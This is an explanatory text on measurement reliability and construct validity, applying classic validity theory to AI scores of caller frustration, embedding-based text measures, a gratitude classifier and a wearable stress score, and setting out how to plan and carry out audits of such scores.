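Suppose anxiety and poor sleep have a true correlation of 0.50, an app measures anxiety with a reliability of 0.80, and a short sleep diary has a reliability of 0.60. The observed correlation will be about 0.50 × √0.48, or 0.35. Even if anxiety and poor sleep were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only 0.69.

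A weak correlation between a model's output and its labels may be due to poor labels, even if the model is good. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but it does not make any individual's score more accurate. The correction also fails if the errors in the two scores are related. For example, when both scores rely on the same faulty transcript, their shared errors can raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

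### When annotators disagree

So far, this section has treated disagreement between raters as error. For subjective labels such as emotions, it may also mean that the construct is ambiguous. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of annotation problem, based on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers. When listeners label frustration in call-centre recordings, a tired listener might ignore the instructions (error). The instructions might not say whether sarcasm counts as frustration (ambiguity), or the recording might be too short for anyone to tell (impossibility). Listeners might have different ideas of how a frustrated person sounds (subjectivity). The annotators might also be unsuitable for the task (identity), as when an AI system supplies ratings that should record human preferences.

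These problems need different remedies. Retraining the listeners will not help if the instructions are unclear. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as the annotators' mistake and refused to pay them.

One way to tell error from subjectivity is to ask the same people the same questions again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) did this for four language tasks and found that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. Two annotators who shared the same view and were equally inconsistent would also disagree about 25% of the time, so only disagreement beyond that baseline suggests that they see the material differently. Researchers rarely have this baseline. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, the study found 56 that reported this kind of consistency.

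Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tried to separate the sources of disagreement statistically. They used a dataset in which four annotators looked at 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether one sentence follows from the other, and explained their answers. Two months later, the annotators reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. Some annotators were much stricter reviewers than others, and some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasoning unusually often. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people, but their figures look more mixed. Differences between the sentence pairs affected acceptance about twice as much as which annotator was reviewing whose reasoning, and a stricter reviewer does not necessarily interpret the sentences differently.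 Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much people differ.

A majority vote hides real differences in how people interpret what they hear. If six listeners hear frustration and four hear resignation, the model is trained only on "frustration". *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) argues against majority votes in speech emotion research for this reason. Training on all the labels preserves the disagreement, but it also preserves mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which introduced the dataset that Chew and colleagues used, found that errors are often hidden among legitimate differences. If repeated ratings show that listeners consistently mean different things by "frustration", adding listeners only produces a more stable average of several constructs. The designers then need to define which construct they want to measure, or report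 a separate score for each.

### Why a reliable score can still be wrong

A score cannot be valid for ranking people if it is mostly random error. The attenuation formula limits a score's correlation with the construct to the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 allows a correlation of at most 0.70. But high reliability does not guarantee a high correlation, because the true score in classical test theory is only the average result of a procedure, which includes any error the procedure makes consistently.

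The previous section's three listeners all mistake a regional accent for irritation. Suppose real frustration accounts for 50% of the variance in their average rating, accent for 30% and random error for 20%, and accent is unrelated to frustration. The reliability is 0.80, because accent counts towards the true score, but the average rating's correlation with frustration is only 0.71. If the company uses thirty such listeners instead of three, the error variance falls to a tenth and the reliability rises to 0.98. The correlation with frustration rises only to 0.78, and adding more listeners cannot raise it above about 0.79.

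## How is the validity of a score tested?

In the previous section's example, thirty listeners' average rating of frustration had a reliability of 0.98 but still partly reflected the callers' accents. Messick (1995) called this fault construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that scores vary with something other than the construct. He paired it with construct under-representation, in which a score leaves out part of what the construct covers. A frustration score based only on swear words would miss callers who stay polite while getting angry. It would also be high for a cheerful caller who swears a lot, so one score can have both faults.

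Irrelevant variance sometimes makes a test too easy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* discusses tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. A candidate who copies the assistant's answer can get the same mark as a skilled user, so the test measures the AI.

Trying to fix one fault can worsen the other. If a developer adds loudness to the frustration score, the software may detect frustration in callers who choose their words carefully but raise their voices. It may also give higher scores to people who speak loudly because they are hard of hearing or have a bad line.

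### Seven kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach sort the evidence for a score into seven aspects of validity. The table applies them to software that scores callers' frustration.

| Aspect | Question | A possible test | A result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Supervisors listen to the highest- and lowest-scoring calls | Many of the highest-scoring callers sound content |
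| Content | Does the score cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Experts compare the written definition with the labelling guide and the code | The definition includes sarcasm, but the guide tells listeners to ignore it |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with validated measures of the same construct? | Callers fill in a validated questionnaire after the call | The two measures hardly correlate |
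| Discriminant | Does the score stay distinct from measures of other things? | Researchers compare callers with different accents who report equal frustration | Callers with one accent score higher |
| Predictive | Does the score predict related things that it does not use? | Researchers count later complaints | High-scoring callers complain no more often than others |
| Hypothesis | Does the score support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Researchers compare short and long waiting times | Callers who waited 40 minutes score no higher |
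| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | The company follows employees and callers after it introduces the score | Employees start to transfer difficult callers to colleagues |

A plausible score is weak evidence of validity, because plausibility depends on who is judging, but an implausible score is a good reason to stop. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Few people would believe that his teaching had changed that much.

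To test content validity, Jacobs and Wallach ask whether the construct has several competing meanings, whether the score uses the right inputs, and whether it combines them correctly. If a researcher measures socioeconomic status by income alone, an artist with a low income and a large fortune will score too low, because the score leaves out wealth. Wallach and colleagues give an example of inputs combined incorrectly, a software bug that leaves one of the patterns out of their count of demeaning text.

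Convergent evidence is hard to interpret. Sarah Wysocki, another American teacher, received a low score from a model of this kind although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all rated her highly. The disagreement counts against the model, but someone still has to judge whether the ratings measured her teaching better than the model did. Jacobs and Wallach also quote an old dilemma that people distrust a new measure that disagrees with an established one, but do not need one that agrees with it perfectly. Ideally, the new measure differs slightly, in ways its developer can explain.

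A correlation counts against a score's discriminant validity only if the construct cannot explain it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of language models' results on tests of mathematical reasoning, which correlate with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data. By contrast, socioeconomic status in the United States is closely related to race and somewhat related to gender, so a measure of status that did not correlate with race would be suspicious.

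To test predictive validity, a researcher checks whether a score predicts something outside the score, such as complaints that callers make weeks later. This differs from the usual check that a model predicts its labels on new data, which uses more of the same labels. Hypothesis validity is similar to predictive validity, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that the boundary between them is unclear. Some traditions merge the two.

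The consequences of a score can reveal faults that the other tests missed. Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger found that one widely used teacher-rating system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and pupils learning English. Jacobs and Wallach concede that better teachers may have avoided those schools, but they think it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequalities. The pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right, but the school district can use it to decide what to investigate next.

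None of these tests gives a simple pass or fail. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that people should demand stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

### The nomological network

A correlation is evidence for or against a score's validity only if there is a theory of what should correlate with what. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe.

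Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the example of an imaginary test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further evidence favors anxiety. The test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Patients with anxiety disorders have the highest average score. The test has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. A theory of anxiety predicts all these results, including the near-zero correlations.

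A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose callers who waited 40 minutes have no higher frustration scores than callers who waited two. The software may not measure frustration, or the theory may be wrong, perhaps because long waits make people bored and resigned. The study may also have been badly designed, for instance if it missed the most frustrated callers because they hung up before anyone answered. Cronbach and Meehl allow a developer to revise either the test or the theory, but only if the developer then checks the revision on new data. But they say people who want to use a published test should treat negative evidence from a sound study as a "stop sign" until someone resolves the conflict.

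Correlations can also give rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetical knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance is irrelevant. If it correlates at 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that requires creativity, at least 36% is relevant, though this limit is tentative because the test and the puzzle may share something other than creativity. The share that reflects creativity would therefore lie between 36% and 84%.

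According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists do this sort of work, and the validity of many popular measures is unknown. One reason so few do it may be that the nomological network came without a procedure. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* describes the matrix as partly an attempt to supply one.

### Separating the trait from the method

Two scores can agree because they measure the same thing, or because they come from the same kind of procedure. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. He found this unreasonably high and blamed a "halo effect", in which a rater's general impression of a person affects every rating.

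In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the scores with one another.

Suppose a company wants to measure callers' frustration and confusion. Callers rate both in a questionnaire after the call, and software scores both from the recording. In the invented results below, the numbers in brackets are reliabilities and the rest are correlations.

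| | Frustration, questionnaire | Confusion, questionnaire | Frustration, software | Confusion, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Confusion, questionnaire | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Frustration, software | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.95) | |
| Confusion, software | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | (0.95) |

Campbell and Fiske begin with the correlations between different measures of the same trait, which here are 0.45 for frustration and 0.35 for confusion. These should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.20 and 0.25. The software meets both requirements.

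The software's frustration score fails the next test, which requires a measure to correlate more strongly with another measure of the same trait than with a measure of a different trait that uses the same method. The score correlates at 0.45 with callers' own reports of frustration, but at 0.75 with the software's confusion score. Callers distinguish the two feelings fairly well, since their reports of them correlate at only 0.30. Much of the overlap between the software's two scores therefore probably comes from the software, which may, for example, raise both when someone speaks loudly. A developer who reported only the 0.45 and the 0.35 would have missed this overlap.

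Campbell and Fiske's remaining check is whether the traits correlate with each other in the same pattern under every method. If frustration correlates more strongly with confusion than with boredom in the questionnaire, it should do so in the software's scores as well. This check requires at least three traits.

When Campbell and Fiske applied their checks to published data, most tests did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Results from the George Washington Social Intelligence Test gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate ability. Three of the test's parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness.

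In a study of 124 clinical psychologists, 13 of 22 personality traits gave results clearly better than chance across ratings by staff, teammates and the psychologists themselves. But even for assertiveness, which was among the best, the psychologists' self-ratings correlated slightly more with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were (0.48) than with ratings of how assertive they were (0.46).

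The matrix works only if the methods are very different. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, with agreement between very similar ways of measuring the same trait at the reliability end and agreement between very different ways at the validity end. Agreement between two neural networks trained on the same three listeners' ratings is close to the reliability end, even if the networks' designs are very different. The callers' own reports would be better evidence of validity because they do not depend on how a caller sounds to strangers.

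### The Construct Validity Protocol

Researchers who study text have particular trouble separating the construct from everything else. They often represent a text by an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then measure the distance between two embeddings and name it after a construct, such as calling a scientific paper's distance from earlier papers "novelty". Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this practice "measurement by renaming" in *The Proxy Presumption*.

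Suppose that an embedding kept a paper's ideas and its vocabulary in separate parts. The squared distance between two papers would then be

squared distance = squared difference in ideas + squared difference in everything else

If two papers differ by 1 unit in their ideas and 3 units in their vocabulary, the squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10, and vocabulary accounts for 90% of it. A paper could look highly novel because its field uses unusual jargon.

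Real embeddings do not even keep the construct separate from irrelevant attributes such as topic and style. Li and colleagues adapt a known proof that training a model without labels cannot identify which of its dimensions is the construct. They assume that the construct and the irrelevant attributes are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Rotating the axes then mixes the construct with topic and style on each new axis, yet the rotated model fits the texts exactly as well as the original. The texts alone therefore cannot establish that a distance is a good measure of the construct, although it may be one.

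The proposed remedy is the Construct Validity Protocol. Researchers first define the construct, list the attributes that should not affect the score, and collect example texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the construct. They then design the score to reduce the influence of the unwanted attributes. One proposal is to have a language model rewrite each text to remove the construct but keep the topic. Researchers then score both versions and take the difference. Finally, they run a set of tests and report the results on "Validity Cards".

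Li and colleagues give the most weight to two regressions. The first predicts the score from unwanted attributes, such as topic or style. If the prediction is almost perfect, the score may measure little more than those attributes. The second tests whether the score helps predict an independent human judgement of the construct after controlling for the unwanted attributes.

### A test of a gratitude score

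Li and colleagues demonstrate part of the protocol on GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments. Three to five raters read each comment and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, the writer expressed (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020, *GoEmotions*). Li and colleagues chose the gratitude label, and their score is a model's estimate of the probability that a comment carries it.

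They first tested whether the score was stable. They built eight variants of it from two closely related language models, two ways of combining the numbers for individual words, and text with or without capitals and punctuation. On 2,000 comments, the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.85 for a single variant and 0.98 for the average of all eight. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the second figure from the first. Because the variants were all quite similar, the result shows little more than that small technical choices don't matter much.

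The next test measured how much of the variance in the score was explained by unwanted attributes. Length and style, such as the number of exclamation marks, explained 2%. A set of topic features explained 78%, and adding length and style to these barely increased that figure.

In the last test, Li and colleagues measured how well each set of variables predicts the human labels. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comment with the gratitude label ranks above a randomly chosen comment without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The topic, length and style features alone reached 0.966. Adding the gratitude score raised this to 0.983, which halved the share of pairs in the wrong order from 3.4% to 1.7%.

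The "topic" features that explain 78% of the gratitude score may capture expressions of thanks as well as topic. If they captured only topic, the result would cast serious doubt on the score. The features are weighted counts of the words in each comment, compressed into a smaller number of variables, and Li and colleagues do not report removing words of thanks. In GoEmotions, "thanks" and "thank" are the words most strongly associated with gratitude, with values of 75 and 69 on a scale where anything above 3 is highly significant. The only word more strongly associated with any emotion is "love", with the emotion love. The three comments that Li and colleagues list as their highest-scoring examples are "Thanks!!", "Thank you!" and "Thanks".

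So the topic features very probably contain the main indicator of gratitude. This would also explain why they predict the labels with an AUC of 0.966, since knowing that a comment is about football or cooking could hardly identify gratitude that well. The 78% therefore mixes legitimate evidence of gratitude with any influence of the comment's subject, and does not show how much comes from each.

Whether "thanks" is an unwanted influence depends on how the construct is defined. GoEmotions asked raters what emotion the writer expressed, and saying thanks is an obvious way to express gratitude. But if the construct is how grateful people feel, "thanks" is partly just politeness. It can also be part of an insult. One comment that the model wrongly scored as grateful begins "Yeah thank you you ungrateful". A more informative test would remove words of thanks from the topic features, or represent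 the topic by the comment's Reddit forum, and see how much of the 78% remains.

The rise in AUC also gives no independent evidence that the raters' choices reflect gratitude. The protocol requires an independent judgement of the construct, but here the score is a prediction of the same label that it then helps to predict. The rise does show that embeddings contain information about the raters' choices that word counts do not capture, perhaps from word order.

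### How often do researchers run these tests?

Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, all of which proposed measures of social or psychological concepts such as ideology, hate and emotion.

| Evidence | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Face and content | 6 | 11 | 0 |
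| Reliability or stability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of outside outcomes | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Separating the construct from other causes | 0 | 14 | 3 |

None of the 17 papers fully showed that its measure was distinct from things like topic, style and length. Only one paper received full marks for convergent evidence, and it was also the only one to receive them for prediction. It measured how teachers build on what their pupils say and linked the measure to satisfaction with the teaching.

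Li and colleagues selected influential papers, so their counts do not describe the field as a whole. They also report no check of whether a second person would have given the same marks. Their standard is demanding enough that their own gratitude score would not earn full marks for discriminant evidence, since topic features explain 78% of it. Still, the contrast between the rows is too large for a few disputed marks to remove. Researchers in this sample usually showed that raters agreed with one another, but seldom tested whether the ratings measured the intended construct.

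Li and colleagues argue that larger language models will not make these tests unnecessary, because a better embedding preserves more of everything in a text, including topic and style. This is a fair point about distances between embeddings, but it applies less directly when someone asks a large model to read a comment and rate the writer's gratitude, because the model can use the definition in the instructions. Researchers can test such a rating in the same ways.

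### Must the attribute exist?

All of these methods treat validity as a matter of how well evidence supports an interpretation. *The Concept of Validity* (2004), by the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, argues that this confuses validity with the process of checking for it. The paper defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can help people find out whether a test meets this definition, but even a high correlation does not make a test valid. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure reading ability because reading ability has no effect on it.

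The definition is useful because it makes researchers ask how the attribute could produce the score. It also suggests experiments. For example, a company could make randomly chosen callers wait longer and see whether their frustration scores rise. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended checking whether a test detects changes an experimenter causes, so the two camps would sometimes run the same study.

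However, they would describe the result differently. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated" to be correct, and few psychologists could prove that frustration exists as a single quantity. Borsboom and colleagues can answer that a claim may be true or false even when nobody can check it. But a call centre deciding whether to use a score next month needs to know how good the evidence is.

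The causal condition is also easy to meet. In the previous section's example, frustration accounts for 50% of the variance in the three listeners' average rating, and accent accounts for 30%. If frustration exists and differences in it cause differences in the rating, the rating satisfies the definition. But a manager who compares employees by their callers' ratings would still want to know that accent accounts for 30% of the variance.

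Formative constructs such as socioeconomic status do not cause their indicators, so under this causal definition of validity, no index of status could be a valid measurement. Defenders of the definition could accept this and call the index a summary. The developer would still have to justify what the summary includes and what it is for, which is much the same work as validating a measurement.

### Does validation neglect theory?

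In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron made a different complaint, about how questionnaires on well-being are validated. They accept the logic of construct validation, since it weighs many kinds of evidence together, but object that researchers avoid theory in practice. Researchers check that a questionnaire has good statistical properties and correlates with what common sense would suggest, but hardly ask what well-being is.

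Suppose a well-being app asks five questions about mood and one about whether life feels meaningful. The question about meaning correlates weakly with the others, so the developer drops it, and the questionnaire's internal consistency improves. The developer cannot tell from statistics whether this was sensible, because that depends on whether well-being is simply feeling good or also includes having a meaningful life. If it includes a meaningful life, dropping the question removed part of the construct.

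Cronbach and Meehl would have agreed, since they insisted that a developer must state the theory clearly enough for others to reject it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on people and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades one that a test works may persuade the other that it fails. The complaint is therefore about researchers' practice, not the original idea of construct validation. The review by Li and colleagues suggests that this practice extends beyond research on well-being. In it, 7 of the 17 papers received only partial marks for defining their constructs, which the criteria reserve for definitions that rest mainly on a dataset's labels or a chosen proxy.

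Schimmack also thinks researchers neglect what Cronbach and Meehl asked for, but his remedy is more rigorous quantitative testing. That would help only if the theory behind the tests were explicit. The developer of the well-being app could not use more precise correlations to decide whether to keep the question about meaning. But philosophers have long disagreed about well-being, and a health service cannot wait for them to agree. It can choose a definition, publish it and defend it, so that people who hold a different view know the score is not meant for them.

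### Do consequences belong to validity?

Psychologists traditionally divided validity into content, criterion and construct validity. Messick (1993), in *Foundations of Validity*, called this division fragmented and incomplete, especially because it left out the values implied by a score's meaning and the social consequences of using the score. Jacobs and Wallach follow him and argue that people should not use measurements where doing so would compromise values they want to uphold.

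Critics agree that consequences matter but do not want to count them as part of validity. The American testing specialist James Popham argued in 1997 that doing so only confuses people about whether a score is accurate. Jacobs and Wallach's own example of a kitchen shows how this could happen. Suppose a builder measures a wheelchair user's standing height correctly and sets the worktop accordingly, so that she cannot reach it. Calling the measurement invalid might lead someone to check the ruler, when the builder's mistake was to measure standing height at all.

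Supporters can answer that the builder measured standing height to decide how high the worktop should be, and it was a bad guide for that purpose. The same number could still be valid for another purpose. They can also make a practical argument that if consequences fall outside validity, a vendor can publish an excellent validation study and leave the harm for someone else to investigate.

Messick held that a bad outcome counts against a score's validity only when it arises from under-representation or irrelevant variance, which is a narrower position than critics sometimes suggest. The counselling app from an earlier section offered help to fewer people in group B because members of that group scored half a point too low at every level of anxiety. This is a fault in the measurement, and correcting the score would remove it. Suppose instead that the app measured both groups equally well,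 and that group B received fewer offers because its members were less anxious. Someone might still object that the cut-off was too high or that the service had too few counsellors, but changing the score would not answer either objection.

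## How is an audit planned, carried out and documented?

An auditor who ran every test from the previous section on one score might never finish. In a 1990 essay, Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, set out a way to choose among these tests. The auditor first writes down what people want to conclude from the score and everything that must be true for that conclusion to hold, which Kane called the interpretation/use argument. The auditor then looks for evidence for and against each point, which produces the validity argument.

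Suppose a hospital gives its nurses wristbands that measure heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Software turns the two signals into a "stress" score from 0 to 100. When a nurse's score stays above 70 for ten minutes, a manager gets an alert and offers the nurse a break. The vendor claims that nurses with such scores are stressed and that a break will help them.

*Validation of educational assessments* explains that a claim of this kind rests on a chain of inferences, any of which may be unjustified. The chain for the wristband has four inferences.

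| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from observation to score | The band records pulse and sweating correctly | A chest strap shows a different heart rate when the nurse walks |
| Generalisation: from one score to repeated conditions | Another band, or the other wrist, would give about the same score | Two bands on the same nurse disagree |
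| Extrapolation: from score to construct | The score rises with stress and with little else | A flight of stairs raises it as much as an emergency does |
| Decision: from construct to action | Breaks help nurses whose scores are above 70 | Breaks at random times help just as much |

For theoretical constructs, Kane splits the third link in the chain of inferences in two. The auditor asks whether the score represents the attribute and whether a theory of the attribute explains the scores. Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, applied this longer chain to a health literacy questionnaire. They found 57 pieces of evidence in 11 papers and sorted them under the five inferences, but did not judge the strength of the evidence. The argument can therefore be weak even when every inference has evidence listed under it.

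Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes Kane's rule that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and adds that the links may not form a chain at all. The wristband's vendor might show that the score rises when seated students do mental arithmetic, while a separate study finds that breaks reduce exhaustion among nurses. Both studies could be sound, but neither would show that the score identifies the nurses who need a break. Reynolds suggests checking whether each study ends where the next one begins, with the same object, people, conditions, outcome and period. In a real case of a missing link that Reynolds describes, vendors of legal-research software advertised that its design prevented invented answers, but a later evaluation found such answers to more than 17% of queries.

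Under Kane's approach, even a short argument can be useful, though a full one can be long. The full argument for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, filled a book, and critics have called the approach impractical, according to *The interpretation-use argument*. By contrast, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* fits its argument for a test of AI skills into one table. The table shows that only the scoring and the placement of the pass mark have any support so far, all of it from simulations.

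The chain also suits people who want to keep a score's meaning separate from its use, as Cizek does in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*. In the wristband's table, the first three rows cover the score's meaning and the last covers its use, so an auditor can report the two separately.

### Why a bodily signal is weak evidence of stress

The third link is the hardest to establish for the wristband. Stress can make the heart beat faster and the palms sweat, but so can exercise and heat. Caffeine can also affect both signals. Eiko Fried, a psychologist at Leiden University, notes in the university's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025) that excitement or sexual arousal can also make the heart beat faster.

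A vendor can show in a laboratory that stress usually raises the score, but the manager has to infer stress from a high score, which is much less certain when many states produce the same signal. Suppose nurses are stressed in 10% of ten-minute periods. The score passes 70 in 80% of those periods, and also in 30% of the others, because nurses walk fast, drink coffee and work on hot wards. In 1,000 periods, 80 alerts would be for stressed nurses and 270 for nurses who are not stressed, so only 23% of alerts would be correct. If a motion sensor removed half of the false alerts and none of the correct ones, still only 37% would be correct.

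Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues tested the stress score from a Garmin VivoSmart 4 watch in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025). Students in the Netherlands wore the watch for about three months and answered four short surveys a day on their phones. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on heart rate, heart rate variability and activity, but not skin conductance. The researchers averaged the score over the half hour around each survey and compared it with the students' rating, from 1 to 7, of the statement "I feel stressed right now". Of the 781 students in the study, 730 had enough data for the stress analysis.

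When a student's own stress rating rose by one point, the watch's score rose by an average of 0.49 points out of 100, a standardised association of 0.026. Self-rated stress explained about 0.1% of the variance in the watch's scores. Time of day made a far larger difference, with scores 19 to 23 points higher later in the day than in the morning. The relationship between ratings and scores also varied between students, and if that variation follows a normal distribution, the relationship was negative for about a third of them. The association was stronger for sleep, at 0.26 in standardised terms between the watch's measure of sleep duration and students' ratings of how well they had slept.

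Leiden University summarised the result by saying that when the watches indicated stress, their owners rarely reported feeling stressed. This would prove little by itself, because the students seldom reported stress at any time, with an average rating of only 2.4. The near-zero association is better evidence.

Self-reports are fallible too, as Siepe and colleagues acknowledge. They asked only one question about stress, people may interpret the word differently, and low ratings leave little variation for the watch to match. But random error is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.026 between the two measures. Even if random error made up three-quarters of the variance in each measure, correcting for attenuation would raise the correlation to only about 0.10.

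More plausibly, the watch measured something different from what the students reported. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which the same model of watch showed higher stress scores after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. If stress means strain on the body, the watch's scores may have been accurate and the students' self-reports irrelevant. The hospital would then need to show that bodily strain, including from fighting off a virus, is a good reason to offer someone a break.

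The study covered one watch model, which Notebookcheck dates to about 2018 and Garmin replaced in 2022. The researchers also excluded students with moderate or severe depression and several other mental health problems. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that the same model's score does indicate mental stress, though less well than heart rate alone. Both findings can be true, because a score can rise when people are stressed and still be a poor guide to who is stressed, as in the example of the nurses. But if heart rate alone does better, the vendor's formula has made the measurement worse.

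### The steps of an audit

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe argument-based validation as a cycle. Researchers define the conclusion they want to draw, specify the conditions it requires, gather evidence on those conditions, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. An audit of the wristband could follow the same cycle in more detail:

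1. State the claim, including whom the score is for and what people will do with it.
2. Define stress, and record who chose the definition.
3. Break the claim into inferences, and list rival causes of a high score.
4. Choose a test for each inference, and fix the sample size and the pass threshold before seeing any results.
5. Check that the audit's own equipment and software work.
6. Test nurses whose data the vendor has never used, on normal shifts.
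7. Compare the results with the thresholds, for each relevant group as well as overall.
8. Narrow or withdraw the claim where a test fails, and decide what would require a new audit.

The vendor should not settle the second step alone, because it has an interest in a definition that its score already meets. If it defines stress as a fast pulse and sweaty skin, the wristband will measure stress almost perfectly, but a manager who reads "stress" on a screen will understand something else. Nurses, who know what overwhelms them on a shift, and occupational psychologists, who know which kinds of strain make people ill, can help with the definition. A reasonable rule is that the definition must match what users will understand the score's name to mean, and that the people being scored can object before testing starts. An outside auditor can also test the vendor's own assumptions, as Rhea and colleagues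 did without taking a position on whether personality is a meaningful construct.

Auditors fix thresholds in advance so that nobody can move them to suit the result. *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes a rating scale for AI agents, predicts that agents with higher ratings fail less often when tools or networks break. Before the main study, it sets the smallest correlation of interest at 0.3 in either direction. For the wristband, a threshold tied to the decision would be more useful than a correlation. The hospital might require that at least half of all alerts go to nurses who say they are stressed.

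The sample must also be large enough that failing to find a relationship is informative. With 20 nurses, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.6 or higher, so a result of "no significant relationship" would be weak evidence that none exists. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, met this problem when they audited a test of whether AI can recognise a drone's intentions from video. They checked whether image features carried information about how fast the drone was approaching. The best correlation from their main method was 0.08, but the method could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.60 or more, so they did not conclude that the information was absent. They also listed, for each verdict, what evidence would make them withdraw it.

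The sixth step can greatly change the result. In Su and Zhang's audit, a classifier that used only the drone's position and size in the picture was right 94% of the time on flight paths included in its training data, but only 41% of the time on new ones. A model that scores stress could similarly learn to recognise particular nurses who are often stressed.

### What different auditors can test

Rhea and colleagues distinguish audits by who carries them out. The vendor's employees carry out an internal audit, employees and outsiders work together on a cooperative audit, and fully independent auditors carry out an external audit. What auditors can test depends largely on their access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms for this access. Black-box access lets auditors enter data and see the output. White-box access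 also lets them inspect the model's internal calculations. Outside-the-box access can include code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

| Audit | Usual access | What it can test in the stress score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | All three kinds | Which signal or rule causes a high score, and how the vendor chose its training labels | The vendor benefits from a good result |
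| Cooperative | Whatever the vendor agrees to share | The same questions, as far as access allows, plus trials with the hospital's nurses | The vendor may restrict what the auditors examine or publish |
| External | Usually black-box | Whether two bands agree, whether stairs or coffee raise the score, and whether it matches self-reports | The auditors often cannot tell why a test failed |

A law or contract may give external auditors more access. Even without it, they can learn a lot, as Rhea and colleagues did with the hiring tools Humantic AI and Crystal.

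The Leiden study was in effect an external, black-box audit, and it had the weakness shown in the table. Firstbeat, the company that owns the algorithm, has not explained it in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. Siepe and colleagues plotted the raw scores and found that 57% lay between 0 and 25, with a pile-up at 25, the highest value that Garmin labels as rest. They could only guess that the company wanted to avoid telling people too often that they were stressed. An internal auditor could have looked at the code but would also have worked for the company that benefits from the score, so there is a good case for both kinds of audit.

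### How an audit can produce its own result

An audit is itself a measurement, and its designers' choices can affect the result. The Leiden researchers tried 15 combinations of how many minutes of watch data to average and whether to take them from before, around or after each survey. The average rise in the watch's score for each extra point of self-rated stress ranged from 0.17 to 0.67, so selective reporting could have changed the result by a factor of about four. All 15 figures were very small, however, so the conclusion did not depend on the choice. Reporting every combination was especially useful because the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

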